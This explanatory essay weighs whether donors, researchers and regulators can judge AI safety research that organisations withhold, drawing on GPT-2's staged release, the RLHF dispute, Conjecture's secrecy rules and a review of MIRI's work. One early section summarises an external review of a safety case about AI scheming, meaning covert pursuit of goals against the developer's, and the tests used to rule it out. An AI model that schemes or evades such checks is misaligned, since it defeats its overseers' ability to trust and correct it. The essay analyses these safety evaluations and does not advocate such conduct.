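# Whether outsiders can judge AI safety research that is not published

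## What publication gives an outside judge

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, through accident, or by pursuing goals their makers never intended. Universities, nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies all do it. The field took its publishing habits from computer science, where researchers routinely post papers on a free public repository before any journal has reviewed them, as Axios noted in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). But some organisations withhold part or most of their work, and outsiders still have to make decisions about those organisations.

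An outsider is anyone who must judge a research organisation without routine access to its internal work. A donor, for example, has to decide whether to fund another year of a group's research or give the money to a different group. A researcher has to decide whose results to build on, and may lose a year by choosing badly. A regulator has to decide whether a company's assurance about a new system is good enough, and can make a mistake by approving a dangerous system or delaying a harmless one.

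Outsiders tend to ask whether a group's research is "any good". That question combines three others: whether the organisation did the work it claims to have done (effort), whether the results are correct (soundness), and whether the results would reduce the risk from AI if people used them (importance).

An invented project shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose five people announce that they have spent a year building a lie detector for language models, a program that reads a model's internal activity and flags when the model asserts something it represents as false. They worked full time and have the computing bills to prove it. But the false sentences in their test set were all a little longer than the true ones, and the detector learned to measure length, so the result is wrong even though the effort was real. Now suppose they fix the test set and the detector still works, but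 it needs thousands of labelled lies from the model it is meant to monitor. Nobody has those for a model capable enough to worry about, so the result is sound but nearly useless. Or suppose the detector is both correct and useful, but one member of the group built it in a weekend and the group spent the other eleven months on something else. That should matter to a donor who paid five salaries, but not to a researcher who only wants to use the detector.

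So the donor needs all three answers, while the researcher mostly needs to know whether the work is sound. The regulator needs to know that too, and one narrow point about importance: whether the result covers the particular system under review.

### What a paper supplies

A published paper helps outsiders judge effort, soundness and importance, though not equally well. A paper with data and code is evidence of effort because it is hard to produce without doing something like the work it describes, even if it reveals little about how long the work took. Outsiders can judge soundness because the paper commits the group to specific claims, which critics can challenge, and describes the method closely enough for a stranger to repeat it. The evidence of importance is weaker. Citations show that other people found a use for the result, but the use may be trivial, or one the original researchers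 would have hated. A paper is also dated, so anyone can go back in five years to see what the group believed at the time and who reached the result first, and compare the group's expectations with what happened.

The safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much an outsider can learn from publication in practice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. This one concerned scheming, the covert pursuit of goals at odds with the developer's. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. Tests on stand-in tasks indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary abilities. Google DeepMind also released the tests.

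Six outside reviewers then spent about a day a week on the document for three months, roughly four person-months in all, with very little contact with the company. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The reviewers followed the references behind the claim that severe harm requires "basic" situational awareness, and found that the cited works supported only the weaker claim that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. They looked for the threat modelling behind the premise that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and found only a short paragraph of analogy. They judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

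They also looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a bad code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth. The second example is shakier because Barrett and colleagues had set the bar for severe financial harm at $1 billion, and Knight's loss falls well short of that. Criticism needs checking as much as the original work does, and a reader can catch this weakness only because the review is public too.

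Publication also left many questions unanswered. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy the model or had written it as a research exercise. They did not know whether "the model" meant the bare language model or the model with tools and long-term memory attached. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. If the company had done the hazard analyses that engineers expect in aviation or the car industry, it had not published them. These gaps mostly made it hard for an outsider to judge how important the safety case was, though an outsider could still say a lot about whether its argument held together.

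Posting a paper makes scrutiny possible, but most papers never get anything close to the four person-months of scrutiny spent here.

### Why science publishes

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) gave the classic account of why scientists work in the open. He described four norms that scientists enforce on one another, two of which bear directly on secrecy. He called the first "communism", meaning common ownership. Findings belong to the community, and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Since recognition depends on publishing, scientists have a duty to publish and also do so out of self-interest. Merton saw secrecy as the direct opposite of this norm, citing Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English natural philosopher who kept important discoveries to himself. Later generations admired Cavendish's genius but still thought him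 a little selfish. Merton's point was that secrecy draws disapproval even when it serves no ulterior motive.

The second norm is organised scepticism. Scientists routinely suspend judgement on a claim until they have tested it against evidence and logic, and they mean no insult by it.

Merton used this arrangement to explain what he took to be the near absence of fraud in science. He saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people, and thought cheating rarely succeeds because expert colleagues can check the results. His view of the fraud record looks too optimistic today, and later sociologists proposed counter-norms. NPTEL's *Organisation of Production of Scientific Knowledge and Professionalisation of Science*, an Indian university course, lists "organised dogmatism" among them, meaning that scientists stake their careers on their own findings and promote them accordingly.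 If that description is more accurate, as it may well be, the case for openness is stronger, because a researcher attached to a result is especially unsuited to be its only judge.

Merton observed that scientists mostly answer to other scientists, while doctors and lawyers serve lay clients, who can't easily tell good work from quackery. He thought the incentives to cheat grow when scientists deal mainly with laypeople and control by qualified peers stops working. A donor to a group that publishes nothing is like the lay client, with no outside peers to check the work.

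### Why anyone would hold safety research back

Commercial advantage is an ordinary motive for not publishing research. The motive peculiar to AI safety is fear of what other people would do with the results.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives the standard definition of an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. People in AI safety shorten the term to "infohazard" and use it for the information itself. Bostrom distinguishes several forms. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, because the danger lies in the specific details. The idea of using a fission reaction to build a bomb is an idea hazard, because a capable team can work out the details. An attention hazard arises when the information is already published and the harm comes from drawing attention to the dangerous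 part.

The usual worry in AI safety is capability spillover, the use of a safety finding to make AI systems more powerful. The standard example comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. While trying to understand existing models, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described "induction heads", components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it.

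Other researchers found a second use for induction heads, as a test of rival model designs. Most language models rely on attention, which requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models, a rival design, scale much better but were worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) investigated why, using two diagnostic exercises. One was an induction-head task, in which a model must recall what came after a special marker. Attention scored 100 out of 100, two existing state-space designs scored 35.6 and 6.8, and guessing scored 5. The researchers concluded that these state-space designs had trouble remembering what followed a particular event and comparing items across a sequence. Their new layer, H3, scored 100.

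People disagree about how much that mattered. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* treats H3 as proof that spillover happens, but doubts that this design would ever lead the field or bring powerful AI much closer. One reply to the post went further and denied that any capability gain credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew. A Stanford essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, counts the same episode as a success for interpretability because it led to better models. State-space layers have survived, and *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) lists several language models that mix them with attention, including one from NVIDIA. This doesn't prove that the induction-head finding was responsible, since somebody might have diagnosed the same weakness without it. The spillover was real but its size is unknown, and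 outsiders can argue about it only because both pieces of research are public.

### Between open and secret

An organisation that worries about spillover has several options short of silence, and they leave an outsider in quite different positions.

The mildest restriction on publication is an embargo, a fixed delay before researchers may publish a finished paper. Outsiders eventually see everything, but the field moves so quickly that the delay can take away much of a result's value.

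The harm done by redacting a document before its release depends mostly on whether readers can tell that something is missing. Readers who don't know will misjudge the whole argument, but if they know that step four rests on a withheld experiment, they can still judge the other steps and discount the conclusion accordingly. Barrett and colleagues accept that companies may have to restrict some evidence, and ask them to state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access.

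A third option is to share the work only with selected groups. Those groups can then properly test whether it is sound, and everyone else has to decide how much to trust them.

Under nondisclosure by default, results stay internal unless someone decides to release them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, adopted this policy for most of its research in 2018. MIRI acknowledged in its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support. AI companies have since written their own publication rules using the same elements.

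Organisations often use several levels of disclosure at once. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, has published its rules for doing this. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) sorts projects into secret, private and public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. A private project is open to a loosely bounded group, which might include another safety organisation, and anyone may know about a public one. Every secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which facts they may share more widely. An "infohazard coordinator", in practice the chief executive, knows about all of these projects.

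The rules make it easy to start a project as secret and hard to publish it later. Any member of staff can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. The company wants secrecy by default for any new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities. Moving a project from secret to private requires the agreement of every member and the coordinator. Making it public then requires the agreement of every member and a strong majority of a group of trusted outsiders. One person's refusal can therefore keep a result unpublished indefinitely.

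Conjecture justifies restricting information within the company by calculating how likely a group is to keep a secret. If each of *n* people independently keeps it with probability *p*, all of them keep it with probability *pⁿ*. For 30 people, that probability is 74% if each person is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable.

Conjecture treats a broad range of information as hazardous. Its five examples all concern training neural networks faster. Three are code, techniques, and theories that lead to techniques. The other two are outsiders learning that the company uses a training method already in the literature, or that it is merely interested in one. These two are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense, and avoiding them means withholding much of what an outsider might otherwise use. Even a reading list could reveal something. Ideally, nobody without a need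 to know would learn how many secret projects exist. Staff are to share information about secret and private projects by word of mouth where possible, which protects against leaks but also leaves less of a dated record for anyone to examine later.

Conjecture does ask its staff to admit, when someone asks directly, that they are following a policy that hides things, and to explain why. It does the same in the published policy, where it replaced the section on information security with a note that it had left out the details. Conjecture gave accountability as its first reason for publishing the rules, adding "shame on us if we break this principle", but the principle is caution about leaks. The trusted outsiders vote on whether a private project may go public, and the company may also call on them if the chief executive is suspected of a deliberate leak. Both roles concern what gets out, and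 the rules don't give anyone outside the company the role of judging whether a secret project is correct or was worth doing.

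## What withholding safety research protects and what it costs

Conjecture wrote its rules on the assumption that leaking research would usually do more harm than withholding it. MIRI made a similar judgment in 2018, for its own reasons. Outsiders can't check whether that judgment is right for any particular secret. But the general arguments for it are public, and people have had years to debate two earlier decisions in AI research that raised the same problem.

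### What secrecy is meant to prevent

The usual argument for withholding safety research starts from capability spillover, the risk that published findings also help developers build stronger models. Since models are going to get stronger anyway, anyone making this argument also has to explain why it matters that this happens sooner or that more developers benefit.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected openness to speed up AI development only modestly. He worried more that it would narrow the gaps between competitors, because developers who all have the same algorithms differ mainly in their data and computing power. Suppose a new system works, but making it safe takes another six months. A developer with an eight-month lead can do that work and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead has to skip it or let somebody less careful go ahead.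 A large enough lead also lets a developer accept a safety measure that makes the system slower. On this view, secrecy protects the lead time a developer needs to be careful.

The argument for secrecy assumes that the leading developer is also the careful one. If it isn't, secrecy protects a less careful developer's lead. Bostrom also made an exception for safety techniques, and thought openness about them "unambiguously good" as long as it didn't lead to too much openness of other kinds. Much of the disagreement over unpublished safety research concerns whether that condition holds. He expected safety work to stay relatively open in any case, but a year later MIRI stopped publishing most of its own.

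Publication can also make deliberate misuse worse, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains when. Attackers gain from a paper only if they couldn't have got the knowledge otherwise and can use it, so the moderately skilled gain most. Who they are depends on what the researchers release. A new idea helps strong groups that narrowly missed it, code helps weaker ones, and a trained model helps anyone who couldn't afford to train it. Defenders gain only if a defence exists and they can spread it easily.

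For a software flaw, both usually hold. The maker can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it online. Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted this with a flaw described in a 2003 paper, which showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete fix was to give up master keys and change the locks, building by building. They thought AI misuse would more often resemble the locks, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one fraud, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People routinely identify each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that habit.

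Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh the other benefits of openness, including better monitoring of research spending, so their conclusion does not establish that secrecy is better overall. It also applies to some safety research more than to others. If someone publishes a new way around a chatbot's safeguards while one company runs the chatbot, the company can fix the problem for every user. Publication is more likely to increase misuse once people have copies of the model on their own machines, because the company can't fix those copies.

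Anyone deciding on these grounds has to guess what other people will do with a finding, and such guesses are often poor, as the case of induction heads suggests. Defensive work can also help attackers. Researchers built Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news, so that they could study such text. When they filtered its articles through a detector, the ones that got through were harder to catch. A forger with the same detector could do this too. An organisation that can't tell its dangerous findings from its harmless ones may end up withholding both.

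### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI publicly tried partial withholding in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. It published the paper in February but released only the smallest of four versions of the model. In its report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that people might use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts. The February version had 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and OpenAI followed it with versions of 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

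GPT-2 is only indirect evidence about safety research, because it was capability research and OpenAI withheld the trained models rather than the idea. It is useful mainly because it shows how long other people took to catch up. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University published their own replica to show that withholding the original was futile. All of these people could read OpenAI's paper, so six months is probably too short an estimate for a finding that nobody has described in public.

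OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the November announcement, includes some of what the company had learned during the delay. Survey respondents gave text from the three larger versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the last increase in size added little credibility. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it admitted that it couldn't know of every threat. The delay may have prevented misuse, but it seems more likely that there was little to prevent, because the model's writing was passable at best.

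Opinion at the time was mixed. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had also released Grover in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but wondered about the publicity. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued that the field would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research and would have to create them itself.

The original worry about GPT-2 now looks premature. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. He quotes a retrospective in which Clark compared the problem to trading, where a person can correctly predict what will happen but has little chance of predicting when. Staged release didn't catch on. Companies settled on testing their models, adding safeguards and then releasing them, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026).

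Clark's precedent eventually found a use in April 2026, when Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations doing defensive security work. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* noted that no major developer had held back a system as too dangerous since GPT-2, and that security experts didn't all accept the most alarming claims. The evidence was stronger than it had been for GPT-2, though much of it came from Anthropic. In one test on flaws in Firefox, the model produced 181 working exploits, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic later released a public version with safeguards. Mythos fits Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions for a useful delay much better than GPT-2 did, because defenders could use the time to write patches.

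### The dispute over human feedback

OpenAI treated GPT-2, a capability result, as a possible danger, whereas the dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) concerns a safety technique that became part of a very successful product. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs they rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explained that he had always expected the simple version to run into trouble, partly because people often can't tell whether an action will have good consequences. He wanted it working so that researchers could study how it failed and build better methods on top of it.

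In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Christiano in the comments on the post. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited most of its success to RLHF.

Christiano doubted that RLHF had made the difference. He thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT took off because ordinary people could easily talk to it and hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Habryka later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, which behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but his source was another commenter's guess.

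Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether somebody else would have developed RLHF. Christiano was confident that the team behind ChatGPT would have arrived at it or something equally good. Habryka replied that Anthropic was the only other capabilities company to have set up its own RLHF system in the year and a half before ChatGPT, and he discounted Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

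Christiano and Habryka ended up closer on the size of the effect than they had started. Christiano had rejected the $10 billion figure, but accepted it once he learned that Habryka was comparing it with $200 billion to $500 billion of total AI investment. He guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Christiano estimated that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by perhaps a few days. He expected spillover from safety research to be small in general, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed anything up. He also thought that any delay from holding back would be partly made up later, since people would underestimate AI for longer and then scale it up faster once they noticed.

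Even if Habryka was right on every point, withholding the papers might not have helped much. OpenAI both did the research and launched ChatGPT, so keeping the research from outsiders would not have prevented the launch. By his own account, rival companies had mostly not adopted the method, even though OpenAI had published it years earlier. To prevent the spillover, the researchers would have had to keep RLHF from their own employer or not develop it.

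The Decoder lists RLHF among the safeguards that became standard practice after GPT-2. People still disagree about whether developing it so early was wise, because the answer depends on what other companies would have done. Christiano himself supplied one of the better arguments against developing it early. He had expected the more ambitious methods that build on RLHF to start working on fairly small models, but later admitted that he had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could have worked on something else until larger models were available.

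### What secrecy costs

People usually name four drawbacks of withholding safety research: duplicated work, errors that nobody catches, fewer recruits, and failing programmes that carry on. The evidence for these is mostly argument and anecdote.

In the GPT-2 episode, more than five groups duplicated work by rebuilding a model that already existed. OpenAI found it hard to talk to them because the discussions touched on proprietary systems and it was unclear whom to approach at each organisation. Duplication has some value, because a second team that independently reaches the same result confirms it. But the confirmation is of little use if both teams keep their results private and never learn of each other.

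Bostrom speculated, without data, that developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities. A system that can't do a task fails visibly, while an unsafe one may look fine for years. If he is right, safety research needs outside readers more than capability research does. The gaps that outside reviewers found in Google DeepMind's safety case are one example that supports this. There is no comparable count of errors in papers that stayed private, because outsiders can't read them.

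Secrecy makes hiring harder because researchers build their reputations by publishing. Bostrom thought the desire for recognition was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. An organisation whose applicants care mainly about its mission may lose fewer of them. But secrecy can also keep people from leaving, because someone with five years of unpublished work has little to show the next employer.

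Secrecy can hide failing programmes, which is the hardest of the four costs to document. When a failing programme publishes, outsiders can see that its papers are thin or that rivals have overtaken it. Bostrom mentions that openness lets managers compare in-house research with outside standards, and a secretive organisation loses much of that check. Even a good team can fall far behind its plans, as Christiano's did. In 2017 he meant to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of a more advanced method by the end of that year. He says that both estimates were about two and a half times too optimistic. The programme did produce results that outsiders could see. If it had all been secret, a donor in 2019 couldn't have told whether it was running late or would never finish.

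### A model of rediscovery

A small model shows how these costs and dangers trade off. Suppose an organisation has a finding that somebody else would rediscover and publish after *T* months. If the organisation publishes now, the finding circulates for those *T* months. With probability *p* it turns out to be harmful, and it then does *h* units of harm a month, so the expected harm is *ph* a month. Other safety teams meanwhile gain a benefit of *b* a month. Keeping the secret has a fixed cost *K*, which might include security measures and lost recruits. After month *T* everyone has the finding either way, and the model treats the two choices as equal from then on. Withholding therefore pays if

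*T*(*ph* − *b*) > *K*

Take *p* = 0.05, *h* = 100, *b* = 3 and *K* = 12. These numbers are invented. The expected harm is 5 a month and the benefit is 3, so each month of secrecy gains 2, and it takes six months to earn back the fixed cost of 12. Withholding pays only if *T* exceeds 6. Now suppose that secrecy also leaves an error unchecked, at a cost of 1 a month. Each month of secrecy then gains only 1, and *T* has to exceed 12. (GPT-2's six months matches the first threshold by coincidence.)

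The answer depends heavily on *p*. With the other numbers fixed, the table shows how many months rediscovery must take for withholding to be worthwhile.

| Probability of harm (*p*) | Months needed | Months needed with the cost of unchecked error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | never pays | never pays |
| 0.04 | more than 12 | never pays |
| 0.05 | more than 6 | more than 12 |
| 0.10 | more than 1.7 | more than 2 |

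Nobody can tell a 3% chance of harm from a 10% chance for an idea that no one has used yet, so an organisation could defend either extreme of the table. Nobody can measure *h* in advance either, and even afterwards informed people can disagree several-fold about how much a known technique changed, as they did about RLHF. The benefit *b* is nearly as hard to measure, since no one sees what other teams would have done with a paper they never read. *T* becomes known only when somebody rediscovers the finding and says so. The organisation can add up part of *K* from its accounts, but the accounts don't list the people who never applied. Nobody can measure the damage from an error until someone has found it.

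Leaks also end secrecy, sometimes before anyone rediscovers the withheld work. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the model's weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A leak that early would defeat a plan that needs six months of secrecy to work.

The model also simplifies by using the same *T* for everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that attackers and defenders may differ in how easily they could discover something themselves. If careless or hostile users would need nine months and other safety teams only three, secrecy prevents 45 units of expected harm and forgoes 9 units of benefit, a net gain of 36, which exceeds the fixed cost of 12. If the two delays were swapped, secrecy would prevent 15 units of harm and forgo 27 of benefit, so the organisation should publish. Knowing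 who else is working on the problem may therefore matter more than knowing how dangerous the finding is.

### Who bears the costs

The organisation that withholds the research bears most of *K*. Its staff give up some reputation, and its donors fund any programme that should have stopped. Safety teams elsewhere lose *b*, usually without knowing it. The harm from publishing, *ph*, falls largely on the public.

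An organisation that decides alone can easily overlook costs and benefits to others. If it ignores the benefit to other safety teams, then with the original numbers it will withhold any finding that would take more than 2.4 months to rediscover, when the right threshold is 6 months. If it counts only half the harm to the public, expected harm drops to 2.5 a month, less than the benefit of 3, and it will publish everything. Wanting credit for a discovery is a reason to publish, while a company that wants to keep a technique from its competitors has a reason to withhold it.

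Mistaken publication is more likely when several groups hold the same finding, as happened with GPT-2, because careful groups can do little to stop another from publishing. Suppose five groups have a finding that all of them should keep private, but each has an independent 20% chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is 67%.

Each group may also publish because it expects the others to. A group that thinks a competitor will release the finding in three months sees little point in waiting. In the model it is right, because three months of secrecy bring a benefit of 6 and a loss of 12. But if all five groups held back, rediscovery might take 18 months, and the benefit of secrecy would rise to 36. For this reason Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like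 the whole field to make.

Considering what the whole field should do can also favour publication. Five safety teams may each keep a harmless technique private because sharing it takes work and brings them little, while hoping to read about the other teams' techniques. All five then do the same work separately. Bostrom calls safety a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they contributed, and organisations tend to supply too little of a public good when each acts in its own interest.

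The organisation also has to estimate *p* and *h* for its own work, and it has reasons to set them high. Researchers like to think that their findings are important, and a dangerous finding is an important one. Colleagues who share their assumptions are unlikely to argue for lower estimates, and outsiders would have to see the finding before they could do so.

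## Judging MIRI before and after it stopped publishing

Outsiders found MIRI hard to judge even when they could read its papers. In 2016, two years before MIRI stopped publishing most of its work, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy organised a long review of its research and was still unsure how to judge it. That review is a useful comparison for the later period because it shows how much a rich and patient outsider could learn when it could read nearly all the work.

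### The 2016 review

MIRI then had a budget of about $2 million a year. Its main research programme was Agent Foundations, an attempt to work out mathematically how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. MIRI hoped that engineers who understood good reasoning in principle would be less likely to build a powerful AI system whose reasoning went wrong. The work fell between academic fields, so few people had the right background to assess it.

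MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. The selection leaned towards work by newer staff, as Open Philanthropy had requested. It wanted to know whether an extra hire would contribute anything, and some of the older work might have involved Paul Christiano, one of its own technical advisers.

The twelve reviewers were the four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and, from outside, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Two advisers and one or two outside reviewers read each of the four papers. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought the research mattered. Then the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

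No outside reviewer assessed the fifth result, which concerned "logical induction". MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation. MIRI thought the result was more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy said it would remain substantially uncertain about that until it could read a paper.

The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one notable exception. The advisers estimated that all of it was roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. The comparison is unflattering for an organisation that spent $1.65 million in 2015, although the reviewers saw only a sample of its output. The advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help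 if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, and admitted that it could have made a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. Few of its reasons depended on the papers being good. MIRI had been among the first to describe the problem of aligning AI with human values in detail, and it had drawn other useful people into the field. MIRI's staff had also spent a lot of time on the review. Finally, the reviewers might be wrong, and if they were, hardly anyone else would fund the work.

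Open Philanthropy planned a deeper reassessment in two years. To renew the grant then, it expected to need a stronger and "easier-to-evaluate" case for the research, impressive results from a newer programme on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Outsiders can check much of this for themselves, because Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reports on the three papers that MIRI had published. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered them point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

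The most extensive argument about soundness was over a paper on forecasting with delayed feedback. The paper considered a forecaster who predicts the results of longer and longer computations and learns each answer only when the computation finishes. The forecaster can consult a set of experts but doesn't know which to trust. The paper presented an algorithm that eventually forecasts as well as the best expert, provided one expert makes the best possible use of the available information.

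Only one of three qualified readers, an outside reviewer, found several gaps in the proof of a key step. In one place, the authors had applied an inequality that holds for a fixed number to a number that depended on chance. The reviewer suspected that they could repair the proof with considerable effort. A second outside reviewer complained of hand-waving but didn't report the same gaps, and Open Philanthropy's own adviser thought the technical quality reasonable.

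Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor had written clarifications, and MIRI added them to the paper. Soares said in his reply that the clarifications dealt with two of the reviewer's points, but he didn't mention the misused inequality. Readers can check the revised paper to see whether it was fixed.

The reviewer also objected, less successfully, that MIRI had not tried the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to experts with better records. Soares answered that the paper already contained an example designed to defeat that method. In the example, a single coin toss decides a long run of identical outcomes, and by the end of the run the method assigns a probability of almost 1 to the same outcome continuing. Somebody who had seen only the review would have thought MIRI had overlooked the method.

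The reviewers disagreed more about how hard the work had been. For the same forecasting paper, one thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other estimated a couple of weeks for an expert, and a month or two to write a correct proof. They also disagreed about its novelty. One listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback and noted that some of them already allowed delays to grow without limit, while the other knew of no earlier paper that did.

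But people disagreed most about how important the work was, and the clearest example is the one paper that impressed them. It was about self-reference in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Suppose a program must prove that a new version of itself is safe before switching to it, and the new version must later do the same. Gödel's theorems rule out the obvious approach, because a sufficiently powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency. The paper gets around this with a series of assumptions, each stronger than the last. Adding a stronger assumption lets the system rely on whatever it proved using the weaker ones. The researchers also built a prototype that generated the proofs automatically.

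The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project straight away, and called the results an important milestone. The two advisers who read the paper didn't claim to be well qualified to judge the logic, but both thought it was a real advance on its chosen problem. One rated it about as promising as other AI safety research. The other said it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than typical AI safety research because they expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs.

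That disagreement was about what AI would be like decades later, so nothing in the paper could settle it. Soares thought his own dispute with the advisers was about much the same thing. He believed it would be very hard to make powerful AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasoned, and that basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. He guessed that the advisers were more optimistic than he was about making AI safe without that understanding, and less optimistic that basic research could have that influence. He agreed with much of what they said about the mathematics.

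### Forecasts made before the reviews

Open Philanthropy had asked Soares to predict the reviews before it sent the papers out. He expected most outside readers to be lukewarm. For the forecasting paper, he gave a 35% chance of a bad review, 57% of a middling one and 8% of a good one. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. The reviews were generally lukewarm, as he expected, but the best one went to the theorem-proving paper, which he had given only a 10% chance of a good outside review.

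Asking for predictions was a good idea, because if Soares had said only afterwards that outsiders rarely appreciate MIRI's work, it would have looked like an excuse. But MIRI expected most reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, given how little time they had to talk. If that was true, their lack of enthusiasm was poor evidence against the research, but a donor would need some other way to tell whether MIRI had made progress. Open Philanthropy said it hadn't found a compelling alternative, beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

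Comments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, which Soares published with his reply, suggest that the work is even harder for outsiders to judge. Yudkowsky argued that progress in AI safety mostly takes the form of clearer concepts. He thought the techniques that eventually work would probably have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that most reviewers would think they could have come up with them. In his view, a complicated proof is often a sign that MIRI is still confused.

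Yudkowsky may be right, since many good ideas look obvious in hindsight. But trivial ideas look obvious too, so a donor learns very little from a reviewer who says a student could have done the work in two days. The remaining test is whether other people later find the concept useful, which takes years and can only happen if they hear about it.

Dewey, a sympathetic outsider, published his own assessment in 2017. He put the chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build safe AI at about 20% if there was little other safety research. He reduced this to about 10% because he thought other approaches were more promising. He gave these estimates partly because few AI researchers had become advocates for the work. He knew this kind of evidence could mislead, because he thought MIRI's research on decision theory was good philosophy even though few professional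 philosophers had taken it up. Still, 10% was enough for him to want some of the work to continue, especially as hardly anyone else was likely to fund it, but he was ambivalent about funding MIRI to do more of it.

### One favourable review

Later that year, mainly because of a single review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the annual rate of the first grant.

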